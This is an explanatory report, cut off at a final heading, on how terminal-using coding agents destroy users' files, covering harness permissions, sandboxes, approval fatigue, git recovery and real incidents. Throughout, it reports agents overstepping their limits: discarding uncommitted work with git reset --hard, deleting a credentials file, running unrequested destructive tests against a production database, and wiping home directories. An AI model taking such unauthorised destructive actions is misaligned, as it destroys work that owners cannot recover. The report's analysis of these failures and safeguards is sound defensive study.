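# How coding agents with terminal access destroy data while trying to get past an obstacle

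## Coding agents, terminals and permissions

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next action. Examples include Claude Code (from Anthropic), Codex (from OpenAI) and Cursor. Programmers use them to fix bugs, write features, run tests and install the software a project depends on. The agent often works on the programmer's own machine, where a command that deletes files has the same effect as if the programmer had typed it. Sometimes an obstacle stops the agent partway through a harmless task, and the agent tries to get past it in a way that permanently destroys work.

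In an invented example, a programmer has spent the morning rewriting `report.py` but has not yet committed (recorded) the new version in git, the program that keeps the history of a project's files. She asks an agent to repair a broken date filter and adds that a colleague published part of the repair yesterday. The agent runs `git pull` to fetch the colleague's changes. Git aborts because the update would overwrite her local changes, and it prints an error with instructions to commit them or stash them (set them aside) first. The agent instead runs `git reset --hard`, which returns every tracked file to its last committed version, and repeats `git pull`, which now succeeds. The agent repairs the filter, the tests pass, and it reports the bug as fixed. The reset has erased the morning's rewrite, although every program involved worked as documented.

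### The agent loop and the terminal

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, turns some of that text into actions; Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes how this works. The user starts the harness in a project folder and types a request. The harness passes the request to the model, along with a description of the available tools. The model replies with a structured tool call, for instance an instruction to run `git pull`. The harness may ask the user to approve the call, then executes it and returns the output to the model, which issues another call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session.

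The model therefore receives information about the machine only as text. In the session above, the agent received an error message containing a file name, but not the morning's work or any sign of its value to the owner. The error also arrived through the same channel as successful results, as text for the model to use in choosing its next command. Unless the harness has a rule that applies at that point, nothing in the loop itself requires the agent to stop when it meets an obstacle.

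How much damage an agent's next command can do depends on the tool it uses. Harnesses supply built-in tools for reading, writing, searching and listing files. The harness's own code carries out these operations, so it can identify the file each one touches. Harnesses also supply a shell tool, which runs whatever command the model writes, as if a person had typed it into a terminal. The command can start any installed program, including git, package managers, database clients and `rm` (the standard command for deleting files), or a script the agent has just written. The program runs with the user's permissions, so the agent can delete anything the user could delete from a terminal.

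Those rights usually extend well beyond the project. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm whose scope Zhong and colleagues could establish, 42% involved files outside the project folder. Agents often have good reason to use such files, since package managers write to shared directories and programs read settings from the user's home folder. Agents also need the terminal to run tests and builds, so taking it away would be a poor solution. Some recent designs give the agent only a shell.

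### Rules, filters and sandboxes

Harness makers rely on three guardrails to limit what an agent does to files. The first is a set of rules on the built-in tools. Before making an edit, the harness can check the file's path and then allow the edit, refuse it or ask the user. When Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot asked before writing inside the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor wrote without asking. These rules do not apply to shell commands, so `rm` can delete a file even if the editing tool is not allowed to change it.

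Filters on command text partly close that gap. The harness compares each proposed command with a list of patterns and, if one matches, allows the command, blocks it or asks the user. The default lists in the comparison ranged from 10 rules in OpenCode to about 150 in Claude Code, while Cursor had none. Users can add their own rules. A filter matches only the text of a command, which does not always show what the command will do.

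A sandbox works differently. While a command runs, the operating system restricts the files and network it can reach, whatever the command's text. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the limits apply to every program Codex starts, such as git or a test runner, as well as to Codex's own file operations. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write only to the current workspace and temporary folders, and they have no network access. The folder `.git`, where git keeps its records, is read-only. The `git reset --hard` in the invented session should therefore fail, because git has to write inside `.git` to do it. A plain `rm report.py` would succeed, since ordinary project files stay writable. A command that fails in the sandbox may still run outside it if someone approves.

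In its documentation, Anthropic distinguishes permission rules from instructions in plain language. Claude Code, not the model, enforces permission rules, whereas text in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md (a file of standing instructions for a project) only shapes what the model tries to do. Writing "never delete my files" is therefore a request to the model and does not change which files its commands can reach.

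### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and pauses the run until she answers. It can be a strong protection because the person deciding knows the value of the files, but only if she understands the command and is still reading carefully by the hundredth prompt.

Approval prompts don't always show what a command will do, and people don't always read them. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. They count 31 reports in which an uninformative prompt contributed to the problem. The larger problem is approval fatigue, the tendency of people who face many prompts to stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share of prompts that users accept at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude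 Code* (2026) put it at 97%. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue on its own, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users' rejection of 39% of the plans that Claude presents is more informative, because it suggests that they do read some dialogues.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a prepared coding environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers had no files of their own at stake, so owners may be more careful than this figure suggests, and Anthropic published it to argue for replacing permission prompts. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The environment and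 stakes did not change, so the decline fits fatigue better than indifference.

Permission prompts also take up users' time, and most are unnecessary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. An automated reviewer refused seven of the 720. If its decisions were about right, a person reviewing the same 720 actions would have approved about 99% of them.

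The data shows users responding to permission prompts by approving them without reading, writing broad standing permissions or turning the prompts off. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% had allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

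Full-access mode is a setting in which commands run without sandboxing and usually without approval. Programmers also call it YOLO mode, after "you only live once". In Claude Code it is `bypassPermissions`, or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`; in Codex it is `--yolo`, and in Cursor it is "Run Everything". Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends the Claude Code version only for isolated containers and virtual machines. But by Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in it. Zhong and colleagues list automatic approval as a contributing cause in 80 of their 290 reports.

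### Current defaults

Most users keep a product's default settings, so the defaults matter, and they changed considerably during 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code used to require approval for every file write and shell command. On 14 August 2026, the company began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, replaces the human approver. Anthropic's documentation now lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onward. Scripted runs start in the older manual mode.

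The classifier judges an action by the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It never receives the agent's own explanations, so a persuasive rationalisation cannot influence it. File edits inside the project skip the check, while most shell commands go through it. Before a command that could discard unrecorded work, the classifier also receives git's list of current changes, which is the information relevant to the invented session. It still makes mistakes. An early version let through 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised, mostly because it treated a vague request as consent. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, objected in March 2026 that protections built on a model are unpredictable by nature, and said he would rather have a deterministic sandbox as the default.

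Codex comes closer to that preference. In its suggested mode, "Ask for approval", the agent can edit files and run routine commands inside the workspace sandbox, but must ask the user before going further. An automated reviewer is optional. The interface text in OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions", a help page in Chinese) warns that full access "significantly increases the risk of data loss".

Cursor combines the two approaches. Its *Run Modes* page describes Auto-review, the recommended default since May 2026. Commands on an allowlist run at once, others run in a sandbox where possible, and a classifier reviews the rest. A week before introducing Auto-review, Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" mode for new users, but it kept a separate protection that can require approval before the agent deletes files. Of the other harnesses Zhong and colleagues compared, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had sandboxes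 that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none.

With default settings, a person seldom sees a shell command from Claude Code or Cursor before it runs. The same is true of Codex when the command stays inside the workspace, where unrecorded work usually is.

### Slips, overeager actions and planted text

Some destructive commands are slips, meaning that they did something other than what the agent intended. One agent in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected tried to delete a file named `~`. In a shell, that character also stands for the user's home directory, and because the agent had not marked it as a literal name, the command deleted the home directory. In another report, misplaced quotation marks caused a command to wipe an entire drive. Slips also include Anthropic's category of honest mistakes, in which the agent thinks a shared resource is a test copy, or that someone else's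 branch is its own, and deletes more than it intended.

An overeager action is one that the agent intended but the user never authorised. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts an action as overeager if it lies outside everything the prompt permits, explicitly or implicitly, and either changes the state of the machine or reads from a sensitive location such as a folder of keys. The definition excludes actions that the agent considered but did not take. In the paper's leading example, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files, two of them obvious rubbish. One of the others, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. A test of whether the agent had completed the task would have passed the run, because the rubbish was gone.

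An attacker can also plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. Zhong and colleagues found this technique, called prompt injection, in 21 of their reports. When an agent destroys work after meeting an ordinary obstacle, the cause is a slip or an overeager action, neither of which requires an attacker.

On the most natural reading, the `git reset --hard` in the invented session was overeager, because the agent meant to discard the local changes and a request to repair a date filter does not cover that. If the agent thought the changes in `report.py` were left over from its own earlier edits, the case is closer to an honest mistake. The git error would not have corrected that belief, because the message names the file but not who changed it. Some real cases are mixed in the same way. In one from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched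 the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent had guessed which job the user meant and acted without asking, though the job might have belonged to someone else.

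## What git and the filesystem can restore after a destructive command

In the invented session, the programmer has lost a morning's work on `report.py` and needs a copy of it. A loss is permanent for a particular owner if she cannot restore the old content by a given deadline with a given amount of money and effort.

Whether a programmer can restore lost data depends on her circumstances as well as on the data and the disk. A colleague's copy helps only if she can reach the colleague. A forensic laboratory might be able to recover a deleted file but charge more than the file is worth. Git keeps some discarded content for two weeks, so she may be able to recover from a loss she notices this afternoon but not from one she notices next month. Retyping text from memory doesn't count as restoring it, because she is redoing the work. But deleting a folder of compiled code destroys nothing permanently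 if one command rebuilds it. Losing a file of credentials may be permanent, depending on what it held. She can request a new password, but not a new copy of an encryption key that nobody else holds.

Zhong and colleagues similarly separated the losses in their collection of reports into those that were easy to repair, for example with git, and those that took substantial effort, such as restoring a backup. They classed 40% of the cases with a known outcome as unrecoverable.

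### Where git keeps copies

Git works with three places. The working tree consists of the project's ordinary files on disk. The staging area, or index, lists the file versions that will go into the next commit. The object store, inside the hidden `.git` folder, holds the contents of committed and staged versions.

Saving a file in an editor changes only the working tree. When the programmer runs `git add`, git copies the file's current content into the object store and points the staging area at that copy. `git commit` then records the staging area as a commit and moves the current branch to it. Git therefore has a copy of a file from the first `git add` onwards, even before any commit, but that copy doesn't include edits made since the last `git add`.

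Git can also recover commits that have been removed from a branch. According to git's manual, the reflog records when the tips of branches and other references changed in the local repository. If an agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~3`, which moves the branch back three commits, the reflog still lists the old tip, and a second reset to that entry restores all three commits. The old tip is also available as `ORIG_HEAD` until another command replaces it. With default settings the commits remain recoverable for weeks, although git's manual page for `git reset` lists this reset under the heading "Undo commits permanently".

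The time limit comes from garbage collection, the clean-up that `git gc` performs. It deletes old objects that have become unreachable, meaning that no branch, tag, stash, reflog entry or staging area leads to them. The June 2026 manual gives the default periods:

- Reflog entries expire after 90 days, or after 30 days if the current branch tip no longer leads to the commit.
- Unreachable objects become eligible for deletion once they are two weeks old.

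By default, common git commands start garbage collection automatically when a repository has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs (files that bundle many objects together).

Git counts the two weeks from the object's last modification, usually the moment of `git add`, not from the loss. If the programmer staged a file three weeks ago and an agent discards it today, the next collection may remove git's copy. A little-used repository, however, can keep unreachable objects for months because nothing triggers a collection. An agent can also cut the period short by running `git gc --prune=now`, which deletes unreachable objects of any age but keeps commits that the reflog still lists.

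### Five files and eight commands

Suppose the programmer's project contains these five files when the agent starts:

- `app.py`, which she has committed and not changed since
- `report.py`, an older committed file with the morning's rewrite saved but not staged
- `filters.py`, a new file that she has staged but not committed
- `notes.md`, an untracked file of design notes
- `.env`, a file of database passwords that the project's `.gitignore` list excludes from git

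The table shows the effect of eight common operations. Each starts from this state except `git stash drop`, which follows `git stash`. The results hold if the agent runs the operations from the top of the project and she has pushed her commits to a server.

| Operation | What disappears | What git can restore | What git cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore .` | The rewrite of `report.py` | Nothing | The rewrite |
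| `git reset --hard` | The rewrite; `filters.py` | The contents of `filters.py`, until garbage collection | The rewrite |
| `git clean -fd` | `notes.md` | Nothing | `notes.md` |
| `git clean -fdx` | `notes.md`; `.env` | Nothing | Both files |
| `git stash` | The rewrite; `filters.py` | Both, with `git stash pop` | Nothing is lost |
| `git stash drop` | The stash holding both | Both, until garbage collection | Both, after collection |
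| Deleting the folder and cloning again | All five files and the local `.git` folder | `app.py` and the old `report.py`, from the server | The rewrite, `filters.py`, `notes.md`, `.env` |
| `git push --force` | No local file; possibly a colleague's commits on the server | Those commits, from any clone that has them | Commits that no other clone has |

#### git restore

By default, `git restore` copies files from the staging area into the working tree. The programmer never staged her rewrite, so the staging area still has the old `report.py`, and the command writes that version over her work. If she had staged the file at eleven and kept editing until noon, she would get the eleven o'clock version back and lose an hour of work.

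A user describes a loss of this kind in a post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*. The user had shown the agent the output of `git status` and asked it not to commit certain files. The agent ran `git restore` on one of them, `Biblio/ref.bib`, which removed several new bibliography entries. The user could not recover them from git's history or Cursor's. Going by the post's title, the command ran in a sandbox, but the sandbox did not protect a file inside the project. Cursor replied that the behaviour was a known issue. Another commenter doubted that it was a bug, since the command had run successfully.

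#### git reset --hard

`git reset --hard` deletes new files that someone has staged but normally leaves untracked ones alone. Junio Hamano, git's maintainer, explained the cases in a message to the project's mailing list, *Re: Git reset --hard with staged changes* (2016). If the last commit contains a file, the command restores that version, whatever the staging area holds. If only the staging area contains the file, the command deletes it from both the staging area and the working tree. If neither contains it, the command leaves it alone. In the example, the command deletes `filters.py` and keeps `notes.md`.

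Staging a new file therefore gives git a copy of it but also lets the next hard reset delete the working file. Another message on the list describes an odd result, in which a new file survives one hard reset, the user stages it, and the next hard reset deletes it. Hamano defended the behaviour because a failed merge can leave new files from the other branch in the working tree. If the reset kept them, the next attempt at the merge would stop to avoid overwriting what might be the user's own work. He conceded that a design started from scratch might have left such files in place as untracked.

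The programmer can recover `filters.py` with `git fsck --lost-found`, which finds stray objects and writes their contents into a folder inside `.git`. The recovered file has a long hexadecimal name because the reset removed its real name from the staging area. If there are dozens of stray objects, she will have to search them for a line she remembers writing.

She cannot recover the rewrite of `report.py` this way. The reflog, which people often suggest checking, only helps recover commits. The rewrite was never committed, so neither the reflog nor `ORIG_HEAD` leads to a version that contains it.

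A hard reset can delete even untracked files. Git's manual warns that the command "may overwrite untracked files", and a 2021 documentation patch from Elijah Newren, a git developer, specified that git deletes untracked files or directories that are in the way of a tracked file. If the last commit contains a file called `data`, and the programmer has since replaced it with an untracked folder of the same name, the reset deletes the folder to restore the file.

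#### git clean

`git clean` removes the untracked files that a reset leaves behind. By default it removes nothing without the `-f` (force) option. Adding `-d` makes it enter untracked folders, and `-x` extends it to ignored files. According to the manual, `-n` lists what the command would remove without removing anything. Git has no copies of these files, so it cannot restore them.

`git clean` often follows a reset. One self-described newcomer told the mailing list that various places on the internet recommend running `git clean -f -d` after `git reset` to remove the new files the reset had left. In the example, running both commands removes the rewrite, `filters.py` and `notes.md`, and git can restore only `filters.py`.

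The `-x` option is riskier than its stated purpose suggests. The manual describes it as a way to get a "pristine working directory to test a clean build", which is reasonable to want when a build fails for no obvious reason. But programmers use `.gitignore` both for build products, which a command can recreate, and for secrets or local settings, which they don't want to share. `git clean -fdx` deletes both, and the programmer's disk may hold the only copy of an ignored file such as `.env`.

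Git usually stops with an error before it overwrites an ordinary untracked file, but some operations can also overwrite an ignored file without an error. One patch in a series by Newren is titled "Remove ignored files by default when they are in the way". For example, if a colleague has committed a `.env` on another branch, switching to that branch can replace the programmer's own ignored `.env`.

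#### git stash

`git stash` is much safer because it saves changes before removing them. The manual describes a stash entry as a commit that records the working tree, with a second commit for the staging area. In the invented session, the agent could have run `git stash`, then `git pull`, then `git stash pop`. The rewrite would have survived. The last step might have produced a conflict to resolve, but git keeps the stash entry when that happens.

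A plain `git stash` covers only files that git tracks, so `notes.md` and `.env` stay where they are. Adding `-u` also saves untracked files and removes them from the folder, and `-a` does the same for both untracked and ignored files. If an agent runs `git stash -a` to get a clean folder and doesn't restore the stash, the project is left without its passwords, although they are still in `.git`.

`git stash drop` deletes one entry from the stash list, and `git stash clear` deletes all of them. The deleted entries' commits become unreachable but survive until garbage collection. The manual gives a command that finds them by listing unreachable commits and searching their messages for "WIP", the label git puts on a stash by default. The search will usually miss a stash with a custom message. Once the programmer has found the commit, they can apply it with `git stash apply`, like any other stash.

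In an unusual case, stashing can also destroy untracked files. Elkayam (2026), in *[RFC] builtin/stash*, replaced a tracked file called `foo` with an untracked folder of the same name containing a file, then ran `git stash`. Git restored the original `foo` and deleted the folder without saving its contents. A comment in git's source code labels this a bug. Hamano replied that it works as intended, because a stash is meant to return quickly to a clean state and does not save untracked files by default.

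#### Deleting the folder and cloning again

Programmers sometimes give up on a confused repository, delete the folder and clone a new copy from the server. This works well if they have committed and pushed everything. But deleting the folder also deletes `.git`, which holds any unpushed commits, every stash, the staged copy of `filters.py` and the reflog, and a clone restores none of these. Every recovery method described so far depends on `.git`, so none of them works after it is deleted.

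#### git push --force

A forced push mainly endangers other people's work. Git normally rejects a push if the server's branch contains commits that the sender's branch lacks. The `--force` option skips that check for every branch included in the push. In an example from Git's documentation, someone rewrites history they have already published while a colleague adds a commit on top of the old history. A forced push then removes the colleague's commit from the server's branch. With `--force-with-lease`, the push fails if the server's branch does not point to the commit the sender expects.

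Atlassian, which makes tools for software teams, points out that such a loss isn't always permanent, because a colleague may still have the changes on her own machine. She usually will, since she needed a local copy of the commit to push it. Recovery is less likely if she has deleted her clone, or if the commit was made on a web page or by an automated job. The server may also keep the old commits for some time, depending on how the host runs it.

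### Deletion and overwriting on disk

If git has no copy, the programmer has to rely on the filesystem or on programs that still hold the content. An editor is often the best place to look first. If `report.py` is still open, the undo history may contain the morning's text, as long as she doesn't close the window.

The trash folder will not help, because `rm`, `git clean` and `git reset` do not move files there as graphical file managers such as Finder on a Mac do. Some people install a replacement command that does use the trash, but it does not protect files the agent deletes another way, such as through a Python script.

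On Linux and macOS, `rm` removes a file's name from its folder. If the file has no other name and no running program has it open, the filesystem then marks its space as free. The old contents remain on the disk until new data overwrites them, and recovery software can sometimes find them. Recovery becomes less likely as the agent keeps working, because each build, test run and package installation writes more files. If a program such as a database server still has the deleted file open, the contents survive until the program closes it, and on Linux an administrator can copy them out. Restarting the server, a common fix for unrelated errors, closes the file, and the contents can then no longer be copied this way.

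Solid-state drives make recovery harder still. After a file is deleted, the operating system can use the TRIM command to mark its blocks as free, so that the drive can erase them ahead of time. Reading those blocks afterwards usually returns zeros. Some systems send the command soon after a deletion, while many Linux distributions send it once a week. Advice about undeleting files often dates from magnetic disks, where old contents could remain for months, so on a modern laptop it is safer to assume that a deleted file is gone.

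Overwriting is at least as common as deletion in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Among the cases of actual or demonstrated harm, 44% involved harmful writes, 39% involved deletion, and the rest involved leaked secrets. In some of the harmful writes, agents replaced source files with placeholder stubs or cut files down to zero bytes.

A shell can empty a file without any command that looks destructive. In `python3 export.py > data.csv`, the `>` sends the program's output to `data.csv`, and the shell empties that file before the program starts. If the script crashes on its first line, `data.csv` stays empty and its old contents are lost. `sort data.csv > data.csv` also loses the data, because the file is empty by the time `sort` reads it.

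The `mv` command, which moves or renames files, can also overwrite them. `mv draft.csv data.csv` replaces an existing `data.csv`, normally without a confirmation prompt. An agent can lose many files this way if it tries to move them one at a time into a folder called `archive` that does not exist. The first command renames the first file to `archive`. Each later command replaces that file with the next one, so after a hundred moves only the last file is left.

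Git can restore a committed file whether the agent deleted or overwrote it. For other files, overwriting is often worse than deletion. A missing file tends to cause an error the next time something needs it, whereas an overwritten file keeps its name and may look normal in a listing. The owner may therefore notice the loss later, when the old contents are more likely to be gone from the disk and from backups. Recovery software is also less useful, because much of it looks for the records of deleted files, and an overwritten file's record now points to the new contents.

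### Backups that share a failure with the original

A backup helps only if it is recent enough and survives the command that destroyed the original. Nightly backups are often too old. Last night's copy of `report.py` does not contain this morning's rewrite, and git already has the older version. The same backup could be much more useful for `.env`, which rarely changes and isn't in git.

A later command can delete a backup kept inside the project folder. Suppose an agent copies `report.py` to `report.py.bak` before it runs `git reset --hard`. The copy survives the reset because it is untracked, but if the agent later runs `git clean -fd` to tidy up, that command deletes the copy for the same reason. Deleting the project folder also removes the copy, along with all of git's local records.

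Services such as iCloud Drive and Dropbox synchronise folders across machines, so when an agent deletes a file on one machine, the service deletes it on the others. Whether the owner can get it back depends on how long the service keeps deleted files and old versions. Mirroring two disks protects against a broken disk, but it doesn't keep deleted files for any period because the second disk repeats every deletion immediately.

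The permissions that let an agent delete the original may also let it delete the copies. If an external backup drive stays plugged in and the user can write to it, a command running as the user can delete its files. In a cloud service, one access key may be able to delete both a database and its backups, even if they are on different machines. Sometimes a single deletion removes both, as at the software company PocketOS, where an agent deleted a production database whose backups were on the same storage volume. A git server is more independent than a local folder, but an agent with the programmer's login can usually force-push to it.

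## Blast radius: how one command reaches more than it was meant to

The git commands described above destroy work inside a single project. In several of the worst reported losses, an agent trying to delete a few disposable files deleted a home directory or a live database instead. Programmers call the reach of such a command its blast radius.

A command's blast radius is the set of things it changes, and the excess is the part of that set the agent did not intend to change. If an agent means to delete three temporary files and its command deletes those three and `notes.md`, the blast radius is all four files and the excess is `notes.md`. The blast radius depends on both the command and the state of the machine when it runs, including the current folder, the shell's variables, the links and drives on the machine, and the permissions and passwords available.

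When an agent destroys data through a slip, its command has usually affected more than the agent intended, whereas an overeager action may change exactly what the agent intended. The number of unintended files affected is a poor measure of the harm, since losing one `.env` file can matter more than losing 50,000 library files.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, a post on a personal blog about Codex, uses the term differently, to mean the damage an agent could do without containment, which depends on its permissions and on whether the damage is reversible. This definition is useful for deciding how much access to grant. But it describes the worst command an agent might run, so the blast radius is the same whether the command actually run is careful or careless. It also combines what a command changes with what the owner can get back. In the five-file project, `git stash` and `git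 reset --hard` remove the same work from the folder, but only the reset loses the rewrite for good.

### The same text in different states

Before a program such as `rm` starts, the shell rewrites the command line. It replaces `~` with the path of the home directory, variables with their values, and patterns such as `*` with the names that match. `rm` receives only the resulting list of paths. These invented examples show how the same text can have a small or a large blast radius:

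| What varies | Command | Small blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working directory | `rm -rf *` | In `build`, the compiled files | In the project folder, everything whose name doesn't start with a dot |
| Variable | `rm -rf "$CACHE"/*` | If `CACHE` is `/tmp/app-cache`, the contents of that folder | If `CACHE` is empty, everything on the machine that the user may delete |
| Missing quotes | `rm -rf $OLD` | If `OLD` is `/home/ana/logs`, that folder | If `OLD` is `/home/ana/work logs`, the folder `/home/ana/work` and anything called `logs` in the current folder |
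| Link | `cp new.json settings.json` | If `settings.json` is an ordinary file, that file | If it is a link, the file it points to, which other projects may use |
| Mounted drive | `rm -rf /mnt/scratch/*` | With nothing mounted there, a few local files | With a shared network drive mounted there, everyone's files |
| Credentials | `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "DROP TABLE users"` | With the address of a test database, a table of invented users | With the live address, the real customers |

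A deletion can run in the wrong directory when it relies on an earlier command to change directories. If an agent runs `cd build; rm -rf *` and `build` does not exist, the shell prints an error, stays in the project folder and runs the deletion there. With `&&` instead of the semicolon, the deletion would run only if `cd` succeeded. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user says that Codex was working in the folder `00_DRAFTS`, went up one level and deleted every folder whose name began with 0. A deletion using a pattern such as `0*` in the parent folder would explain that, but nobody has confirmed the account.

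A path can also lead out of the folder it starts in. A commenter in tamnd's Hacker News thread *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* reported that Claude Code supposedly stayed within a directory D but would still operate on `D/../../../../etc/passwd`. Each `..` means the folder above, so this path starts inside D and ends at a system file.

In July 2026, a quoting mistake and a set of mounted drives reportedly led to the loss of part of an archive in Bengaluru, India. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a post on a small security blog, draws on a GitHub issue about the loss. Udaya Kumar P L, who runs a project documenting old inscriptions for The Mythic Society, had asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. He was using WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

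The agent's command searched for cache folders and started a second shell for each one to run `rm -rf "$1"/*`, where `$1` was meant to be the folder found. But the agent had put the whole instruction in double quotes, so the first shell filled in `$1` before the search began. `$1` had no value there, which left `rm -rf ""/*`, equivalent to `rm -rf /*`. Single quotes would have passed `$1` to the second shell unchanged. The usual Linux version of `rm` won't delete `/` itself, but that protection doesn't help here because the shell turns `/*` into a list of the folders inside `/`.

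WSL2 presents the Windows drives as folders under `/mnt`, so the deletion also reached the C: and D: drives. The command ran under `www-data`, a web server's limited account, but WSL normally applies the Windows user's rights to files on the Windows drives, and those would have been enough to delete them. The CyberSec Guru suggests that the command gained administrator rights, which is probably wrong because `rm` does not gain rights by moving through folders.

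The deletion ran for about four minutes. According to the post, the agent noticed and tried twice to stop it, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked both attempts, and Udaya ended it by shutting down WSL. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some sites.

A filter that checks the command as written would have found `$1` but no mention of the root folder. *AIが「ホームディレクトリ全削除」 重要データ消失で相次ぐ悲劇*, @IT's Japanese summary of a post by the software company Docker, describes a similar incident from October 2025. A developer reported that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the root folder and deleted all the files he owned, although he had not switched off permission checks.

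Credentials let a command affect other machines. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that the PocketOS deletion took a single request to the hosting company, made with a token that had far broader rights than the agent needed.

### The home directory as a fourth argument

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository and lost the contents of a Mac's home directory. A copy of the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, includes the command:

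`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three arguments are folders in the repository, and the fourth, `~/`, is the user's home directory. The `-r` option made `rm` delete folders and everything in them, and `-f` suppressed confirmation prompts. The command was meant to delete only the three folders, but it also reached everything else in the home directory that the user had permission to delete.

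Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* lists the losses as the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, years of project files, family photographs and the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. Claude Code's login was in the keychain, so the agent could no longer contact Anthropic's servers. Docker sells sandboxes for agents, so it has a reason to publicise such cases, but its account of how the shell expands `~/` is correct.

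The evidence for the command is indirect. It comes from a diagnosis, quoted by Willison (2025) on 9 December, that Claude gave after reading a log the user supplied. The post doesn't say that the user had switched off permission prompts, though some readers assumed so. One commenter in the Hacker News thread doubted the whole story because they thought someone able to read logs would have had backups.

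The diagnosis calls the `~/` accidental but does not explain how it got there. It may have come from a stray folder named `~`, as in an incident from the previous month described in @IT's summary. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder with that name and later deleted the home directory by running `rm -rf ~`, much like the agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection. `rm -rf ./~` would have removed only the stray folder, because the shell expands `~` only at the start of a word. The arguments in the December command each end in a slash and look like a listing of folders, which could have included a stray `~`, although the post mentions no such folder.

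### GPT-5.6 and the HOME variable

In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, had deleted files while working in Codex. Matt Shumer, the head of OthersideAI, said that it had removed nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, wrote on X that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, he wrote, the user had enabled full-access mode without the sandbox or automated review, and the model had tried to override `$HOME` to define a temporary directory, then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

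`$HOME` is a variable that holds the path of the user's home directory. Many programs look for their settings there, so programmers sometimes point the variable at an empty folder during a test to protect their real settings. The danger comes when someone uses the same variable to delete the temporary folder. Sottiaux did not publish the commands, but these two lines show how the mistake can happen:

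`HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test`

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

The first line changes `$HOME` only while the test runs, so in the second line it refers to the real home directory again. If the harness starts a new shell for each tool call, an agent can make the same mistake by setting the variable in one call and deleting the folder in the next. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes the error as clearing the variable, which would have done little harm on its own. The users lost their files because the model then deleted the folder the variable referred to.

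Confusion over `$HOME` doesn't obviously explain some of the complaints. Vaughan relays a report from the developer Bruno Lemos that the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted and destroyed a production database. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said that the model completed his task correctly and then began a clean-up, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. Both reports are the developers' own accounts.

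According to Vaughan, OpenAI released a first change on 16 July, in a new version of Codex that recognises more forms of forced `rm`. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files* reports that Sottiaux had promised other safeguards and a detailed post-mortem within days. Second-hand summaries describe the later measures. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), dated 20 August, says that Codex now verifies the target of a deletion before running it, and that OpenAI closed a route by which full-access mode could come on unintentionally. Some affected users may therefore not have chosen that mode. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, an anonymous digest, also lists an instruction not to reuse system variables and further safety training. Neither summary gives figures for how often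 deletions occurred before and after the fix.

Checking the target may be the most useful of these measures, if Codex checks the path after the shell has expanded it. A text filter can look for `$HOME`, but a variable with any name can hold the same path. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how this happened to the developer Sebastien Guillemot. Claude was testing a script meant to refuse dangerous deletions. It gave the script the home directory as a test value, which the script correctly flagged as dangerous. The clean-up step after the test reused the same variable name, so it deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from git, session logs and other sources.

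### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

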